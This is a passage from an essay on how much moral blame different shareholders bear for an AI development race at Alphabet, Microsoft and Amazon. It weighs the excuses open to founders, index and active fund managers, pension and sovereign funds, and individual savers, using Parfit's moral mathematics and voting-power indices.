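A 2026 proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee formal oversight of AI won 3.7% of the vote. Suppose an index manager with 2.5% of the votes, about the size of BlackRock's stake, voted against it.

**Need** is high if Google's most advanced systems could seriously harm the public. But the proposal would have done little to reduce that danger, because the same directors could already discuss AI in their risk committee.

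**Proximity** is also high. The manager received the proposal and the arguments on both sides, and it employs staff to read them, so it can't claim it was unaware of the issue.

The manager had some **capability** to make a difference, even though the founders could defeat the proposal. About 160 million more votes would have taken support above 5%, and the manager had about 350 million. Below that level, Alphabet can currently keep similar proposals off the ballot for three years. By voting in favour, the manager could have lifted support to about 6.6% and protected other shareholders' right to propose it again, at almost no cost to its clients.

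Whether the manager was the **last resort** is harder to judge. The founders, the board and the government could all do far more than the manager, but bystanders who each expect someone else to act may all do nothing. Among outside shareholders, only a few had enough votes to take the proposal past 5% alone.

If the manager believed Google's AI was a grave danger and formal oversight would help even slightly, it should have voted for the proposal. If it honestly thought the new duty would change nothing, the criteria of need and capability were both only weakly met, and it did no wrong by voting against the proposal. Under these criteria, it would have a much stronger duty to support a proposal asking Alphabet to back international rules on AI, because those rules could address the danger itself.

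### Whose purposes a company should serve

In a 1970 article in The New York Times Magazine, the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should stay out of such questions. He wrote that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is spending the shareholders' money, and shareholders who care about the cause can donate to it themselves.

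Friedman's argument limits what executives may do without the owners' agreement, but it doesn't excuse the owners. Sandbu starts from a similar premise, that managers act for shareholders, and concludes that managers can't do on shareholders' behalf what shareholders would have no right to do themselves. For example, shareholders who have no right to endanger strangers for money don't gain that right by hiring a chief executive.

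Hart and Zingales reply that Friedman assumes people can separate making money from doing good. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders worried about mass shootings could give their profits to a campaign for gun control, but it might work better if Walmart stopped selling the magazines. AI is an even clearer case. If a company earned $1 billion by releasing a dangerous model early, its shareholders could donate all of it to safety research, but that would not undo the release. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such choices and managers to follow the result.

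Shareholders would have more responsibility if managers followed their wishes, because shareholders would then decide for themselves whether profit was worth the harm. They could decide either way. If most of them preferred a dangerous race, the managers would race, and the shareholders who voted for it would deserve more blame than they do now.

The Swedish philosopher Joakim Sandberg has examined another common idea about investors' duties, that their money is doing good or harm right now. He took it from a Swedish pension company's advertisements, which asked "What are your investments doing right now?" beside pictures of weapons and pollution. Sandbu reports that Sandberg takes the question to be whether investors' money makes a difference. Buying shares from another investor usually makes very little difference. A better question would have been how the pension company had voted its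 shares.

### People who own no shares

An investor who looks only at returns can ignore harm that never reaches the stock market. That harm still counts in judging moral blame, which depends on what happens to people, not on what they own. If AI-driven fraud takes $1,000 from a retired cleaner who owns no shares, no index fund falls by that amount, but the cleaner has lost as much as a shareholder would have.

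Katelouzou's *The Unseen Others* (2024) separates the clients for whom investors act from a wider group whose interests they take into account, which includes the economy, the environment and society. This distinction helps to show why clients' interests can't settle the question of blame. A taxi driver works for the passenger but still has to stop for people crossing the road. Similarly, a fund manager's duty to earn money for savers determines whose returns it should pursue, but not what it may do to other people in pursuing them.

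Hart and Zingales don't fully solve this problem, because in their account outsiders count only as much as shareholders care about them. A duty not to endanger people can't depend on whether the person who has it cares about them.

The objection about consent is also strongest for people who own no shares. A saver in an index fund receives some of the profits from the race and could in theory ask the fund to vote differently. A farmer in a poor country who has never bought a share faces the same danger from a catastrophic AI system, but receives none of those profits and has no vote at any of the three companies.

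## Which excuses hold, and how blame differs between owners

A fund manager accused of backing a dangerous AI race would probably say that its votes made no difference, that the founders were in charge or that it was serving its clients, rather than defend the race itself. These excuses accept that racing may be wrong but deny that the owner deserves much blame. Most of them hold for only some owners.

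### "My stake is too small"

A saver who holds $7,000 of Microsoft shares through a fund has two-billionths of a $3.5 trillion company. Nothing they do with that stake will noticeably affect anyone, so it seems odd to blame them for Microsoft's strategy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore an effect because it was small. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, returned to an example from his earlier book *Reasons and Persons*. Many wounded, thirsty men lie in a desert. Many other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will take the water to the men to share equally. With 1,000 helpers and 1,000 men, each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he would hardly notice. But if every helper ignored effects that small, the men would get nothing.

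Harm can spread in the same way. Parfit imagines drivers in a city like Los Angeles who each fail to repair the purifier on their exhaust. No driver makes the air noticeably worse for anyone, yet many people suffer. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) illustrates the problem with the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, which allegedly harmed many people too slightly for them to notice.

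A small stake is therefore not an excuse by itself. If racing caused $1 trillion of damage and every share contributed equally, the saver's part would be $2,000, which is a lot of harm to do to strangers. But merely owning shares contributes very little, and the effects of votes don't always add up. Parfit also describes a cart that is already full, so another pint just overflows. His standard example of this is voting. Once a director has enough votes to win, further votes don't change the result.

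Parfit first argued that people can act wrongly because of the harm they do together, even if no individual makes a difference. By 1988 he had changed his mind, partly because it is hard to say who belongs to the group. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, points out that the original argument rested mainly on intuitions about cases in which more people act than are needed to cause the harm. If people can share blame without contributing anything, it is hard to explain why Microsoft's shareholders would share it but not its customers.

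In his later view, Parfit considers only what each person's act could do, given what others might do. Supporting restraint can't make the outcome worse if restraint is the right policy, and it will help if enough other investors do the same. An investor who believes in restraint should therefore vote for it if there is any chance of success and voting takes almost no effort or money. If there is no chance, Parfit would ask about the investor's motives. A manager that backs a board because it trusts the directors deserves less blame than one that does so to keep the company's pension business.

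In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) treat unnecessary votes differently. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of acts that was enough to produce the result. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though two could have done it. None of the three was necessary, but it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the rescue. Each walker counts as a cause because each was a necessary part of a pair that could have lifted the trunk. By the same test, everyone who voted for Satya Nadella as a Microsoft director in 2025 was a cause of his election.

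Braham and van Hees also measure how much each person contributed by counting the groups in which that person was necessary. A large shareholder is necessary in more of these groups than a small one. *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* builds on the same analysis but proposes another measure, so there is no agreed way to calculate each shareholder's part. They also warn that causing something is not the same as being responsible for it.

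The excuse fails for a manager with 8% of the votes, who could raise support for an advisory proposal from 10% to 18%. Every vote counts here, even if the proposal fails, because the company publishes the percentage. A saver has a good excuse, though mainly because someone else casts the votes.

### "The founders decide"

At Alphabet, even a manager with 8% of the votes could say it had no power over the result. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet, so together they can outvote everyone else.

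Neither founder has a majority alone, so outside votes could matter if the two disagreed. The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power by counting how often each voter is decisive across all possible combinations of voters in favour of a proposal. A voter is decisive when the proposal passes with their support and fails without it. Each voter's index is their share of the total count for all voters.

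Suppose Page and Brin vote separately and all other shareholders vote as one bloc with 47.3% of the votes. Any two of the three have a majority, so each is decisive when exactly one of the other two votes the same way. This happens in two combinations for each, giving each two of the six decisive positions and an index of a third.

Outside shareholders have less power if they don't vote as a bloc. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) describes a method for companies with many small shareholders. It assumes that small shareholders vote independently and split almost evenly, so a large holder needs only a majority minus half of their votes. At Alphabet, that is 50 − 47.3/2, or about 26.4%. Page's stake is two points larger than Brin's, which puts Page above that threshold and Brin below it, so on this assumption Page would decide every vote.

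That result changes again if the larger outside holders count separately. Vanguard has about 3.5% of the votes, BlackRock has 2.5% and John Doerr, a director since 1999, has 1.6%. The remaining small holders have 39.7%, so a winning group of large holders needs just over 30.1%. Page can reach this with Vanguard alone, or with BlackRock and Doerr together. Brin needs Vanguard and either BlackRock or Doerr. Of the 26 decisive positions, Page has 10, Brin and Vanguard have 6 each, and BlackRock and Doerr have 2 each.

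| How shareholders vote | Page | Brin | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders together | 100% jointly | | 0% |
| Founders separately, everyone else as one bloc | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Founders separately, everyone else independently in tiny holdings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Founders separately, with three large outside holders | 38% | 23% | Vanguard 23%, BlackRock 8%, Doerr 8% |

In the last case, Vanguard would have as much power as Brin, despite having about a seventh of his votes. These figures are only illustrations, because some of the holdings are out of date and the index is very sensitive to assumptions about small holders. When Leech calculated the index for Berisford, a British company whose largest shareholder had 5.8%, the result for that shareholder was 8% or 53%, depending on how the unrecorded shares were divided.

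There is also little sign that the founders disagree with the board. Brin has about 3.59 billion votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports that no director received more than 1.83 billion votes against, executive pay received 2.33 billion against, and no AI proposal received more than 1.51 billion in favour. Neither founder can have used all his votes to oppose the board on any of these.

The excuse that a founder controls the vote is much weaker at Amazon. If the small holders split evenly, any two of Jeff Bezos, Vanguard and BlackRock could decide a vote, so each would have a third of the power. State Street, the next largest holder, would have none, because its votes combined with those of any one of the three would not be enough. Small holders don't usually split evenly, since most support the board. If every share voted, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street would need about 40%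 of everyone else's votes to defeat an Amazon director. That would be difficult, but Bezos could not prevent it on his own. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its large shareholders can't use this excuse at all.

Even at Alphabet, shareholders can send a signal with a vote they lose. John Hennessy chairs both the board and the committee that evaluates shareholder proposals. He won 85% of all votes in 2026, but only an estimated 54% without the ten-vote Class B shares. If 175 million of the votes for him outside Class B had switched, most votes outside that class would have been against him. Vanguard and BlackRock each had more votes than that, so either one, if it supported him, could have caused this by voting against him, although he would have kept his seat.

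But boards can ignore a signal. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* asks Alphabet to move to one vote per share and suggests a deadline of seven years. An estimated 96% of votes outside Class B supported the proposal in 2026, and the board still opposed it. A signal about AI safety would probably influence governments and other investors more than the founders.

A vote also shows what a shareholder is willing to support. If the founders count as two voters, then by Braham and van Hees's test, outside shareholders who voted for Sundar Pichai as a director helped to elect him, because Page and enough of them could have elected him without Brin. If the founders count as one voter, the outside votes contributed nothing. In either case, shareholders who voted against him didn't contribute to his election. The founders' control is therefore a good excuse for failing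 to stop Alphabet, but a poor one for voting for a strategy that the manager believes is dangerous.

### "We only track an index"

An index manager can't sell its Microsoft shares just because it dislikes the company's AI strategy, and clients who chose a cheap fund that doesn't judge individual companies would have reason to complain if it sold them. This fully excuses the manager for holding the shares.

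An index fund manager can still vote as it chooses, because voting against a director doesn't affect how well the fund tracks its index. The manager can't sell its shares in the company, so voting and private talks are its main means of influence. It therefore has more reason to use them well than an investor who can sell.

A fund manager might reply that it wants to stay neutral. Leech notes that many fund managers with large holdings have avoided voting as a matter of policy, but that their voting power is real even if they never use it, because executives know about it. Always supporting the board isn't neutral either. A manager that wanted to take no side could cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Few large managers could say they usually vote this way, since they employ staff to judge each proposal.

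Someone also has to choose which index a fund follows. *ESG fund managers who bet big on tech are worried about blowback* (Naik and Kishan, 2023) reported that funds with explicit environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims held more stock in technology than in any other sector. The largest holdings of the biggest ESG exchange-traded fund were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Investors had turned to technology companies partly because these companies produce little carbon and had earned high returns. A manager that offers an "ethical" index fund full of companies in an AI race has less of an excuse than one that offers the whole market, because it has told savers that someone considered the companies' effect on society.

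### "We must serve our clients"

If a fund manager's staff used clients' money to promote their own views on AI, the clients could fairly object, and some might sue. The manager therefore has a good reason not to give up large returns without clients' permission. A manager whose client told it how to vote also has a good excuse, because most of the responsibility then passes to the client.

Most savers have never given their fund manager an instruction, so a manager that hasn't asked them can't claim to know whether they want the race or restraint. It can claim only to protect their interests as it judges them. It could survey a sample of savers about how much return they would give up for safer AI. This would cost little compared with the size of the funds, so a manager that relies on its clients' wishes without trying to discover them has a weak excuse.

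The excuse is even weaker if the clients would suffer the harm. Suppose racing adds $1,500 to a saver's $100,000 fund but also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI disaster kills them. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $10 million when it assesses safety rules. By that measure, the extra risk is equivalent to losing more than $10,000, so a manager that accepted it for the $1,500 gain would leave the saver much worse off.

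Concern for clients can also be a reason for caution. SOC Investment Group, which asked Amazon and Alphabet about their returns on AI, has urged pension trustees to be careful about buying shares in AI laboratories when they list on the stock market. In autumn 2026 it also asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's listing. Buying new shares from a laboratory can give it money to spend on AI, unlike buying existing Microsoft shares.

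Clients' interests can't justify harming people outside the fund. A manager's duty to clients is hardly an excuse when a vote costs them nothing, but it is a better excuse for declining a campaign that might cost them money or bring lawsuits.

### "We could not have known"

Professional investors have known about the general danger since at least November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month, Naik and Kishan's article quoted Marcel Stotzel, a portfolio manager at Fidelity International, who said AI was already a "short-term risk to investors". He feared that a single unexpected incident could cause a serious fall in the market. The article appeared soon after OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid reports of disagreement over how fast the company should move.

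Stotzel worried more about the technology giants than small start-ups, because "the biggest companies could do the most damage". Fidelity International was discussing safety features with companies, including a "kill switch" for AI systems that went badly wrong. So an investor could ask about catastrophic failures in 2023, even if few others did.

Pension funds and sovereign funds had also noticed AI's risks. The New York City Employees' Retirement System said it was monitoring how the companies it owned used AI. Norway's sovereign fund had told companies to take AI's "severe and uncharted" risks seriously. Generation Investment Management, which former US vice-president Al Gore co-founded, said it spoke daily with companies about the risks and opportunities of generative AI.

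These investors knew much less about how large the danger was. Crystal Geng, an analyst at the asset management arm of the French bank BNP Paribas, said her industry had no method for measuring it. She had asked companies how many jobs tools such as ChatGPT might replace, and none had given her a useful number.

Since then, people inside the industry have given warnings, including in the AI employees' statement of July 2026. Later that year, SOC mentioned the laboratories' own warnings of possibly existential risks in the introduction to its work on AI. Much of that work concerns financial returns and corporate governance, so by then SOC clearly regarded the warnings as common knowledge among investors.

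Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement also gave investors reason to ask about AI oversight. Its chart of which directors oversee which major risks includes cybersecurity and data privacy but doesn't mention AI by name. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams in charge of developing AI responsibly. A shareholder could have asked whether Walker can delay a model and when he must bring a disagreement to the board.

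Uncertainty about the danger doesn't excuse ignoring it. Parfit imagines ten trapped miners threatened by a flood. They are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and a rescuer can close one of three gates. The first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine in either case. The rescuer knows that one of the first two gates would save all ten, but should close the third given the evidence, because each of the others saves only five on average.

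An investor may face a similar choice if it doesn't know whether a company would create more danger by racing or by slowing down alone. Supporting a plan for all the companies to slow down together might be better than choosing either option, even if one of them later proves to have been slightly better.

Parfit also argues that luck shouldn't affect how much blame someone deserves. He thinks two people who attempt similar murders are equally guilty, even if one fails by chance. By this reasoning, two managers that ignored the same warnings about Google and Microsoft would be equally at fault, even if only one company's AI caused a disaster. Parfit doubts, however, that anyone ultimately deserves blame, since people don't choose their heredity or upbringing.

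Ignorance is a poor excuse for a professional investor that has never considered the general danger. It is a much better excuse for missing a safety shortcut that a company kept secret, provided the investor had asked reasonable questions. Savers have the best case for claiming ignorance, because many don't know that they are invested in these companies.

### How the owners compare

The ratings below are judgements about a typical owner of each kind. Owners with more power and knowledge have more responsibility. Profiting from a company's conduct matters less, because it doesn't give an owner control over that conduct. If acting would require a large sacrifice from an owner, others can reasonably expect less of them.

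| Owner | Power | Knowledge | Benefit | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Very high at Alphabet, moderate at Amazon | High | Very high | Low compared with their wealth |
| Active manager | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low to vote, high to sell |
| Index fund manager | High at Microsoft and Amazon, low at Alphabet | High | Low | Low to vote, high to campaign |
| Pension fund | Low directly, moderate through its managers | Moderate | Moderate, for its members | Low |
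| Sovereign fund | Moderate | High | High, for the state | Low to vote, moderate to campaign |
| Individual saver | Very low | Low | Low | Low, but with almost no effect |

**Founders** have the fewest excuses. Page and Brin both sit on Alphabet's board, which met eight times in 2025, so they can ask about any model before its release. Page's shares are worth at least $140 billion. If racing adds 10% to Alphabet's value, he gains $14 billion, but he could give that up and still be one of the richest people in the world. Someone with his power would need to do more than vote for a safety report. He and Brin would need to make sure that release dates don't override safety tests, and have Alphabet commit publicly to slowing down if its main rivals do the same. Bezos would need other shareholders' support to impose this on Amazon, but as executive chair he could propose it to the board himself.

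**Active managers** study individual companies, so they have less excuse for not knowing about those companies' AI work. They can also sell their shares, although that could be expensive. If Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon make up 15% of an index and gain 30% in a year while everything else gains 10%, a fund without them falls 3 percentage points behind the index. An active manager can meet its responsibility without selling by asking each company how it decides whether a model is safe to release, and voting against the directors responsible if the answers are poor. It should also consider the companies' safety record before it buys their new bonds.

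**Index fund managers** earn little in fees from the race, but they control many votes at several rival companies and have professional staff who can read the warnings. They can vote with very little expense or risk, whereas public campaigns can bring trouble with regulators and state governments. They should judge each AI proposal on its merits, publish what would make them vote against a director over AI safety, and ask savers what they want. They should also support laws that would apply to every developer. A manager that did all this would have met its responsibility even if the race continued.

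**Pension funds** usually own too little of a company to influence it alone. Their main power is over the managers they hire, because a manager that ignores savers' votes may still listen to a client with billions of dollars. A pension fund can compare managers' votes on AI, include AI safety in its voting instructions and keep control of its votes where the contract allows. Its trustees have to study the subject and take advice, but they don't need to become experts. A small fund that raised the issue when it next chose a manager would have done most of what it could.

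**Sovereign funds** are in a stronger position because governments back them. Other investors and journalists also notice how Norway's fund votes. The fund has warned about AI's risks since 2023, so it can't claim to be unaware of them. Its gains help pay for public services, which gives the state a large interest in the companies' success, and pressing American companies too hard could cause diplomatic trouble. The fund can still vote in line with its own warnings and explain what a company would have to change to win its support. The state that owns it can also negotiate with other governments over limits on the race, which no private investor can do.

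**Individual savers** carry very little blame. They have no vote at the companies, most know little about how the companies are run, and a typical saver gains little from the race. Moving a pension to another fund could mean higher fees and would not noticeably affect Microsoft. If the fund lets savers choose how it votes, they can spend a few minutes picking the policy closest to their views. If it doesn't, they can ask the fund how it votes on AI. It would be unfair to expect much more than that.
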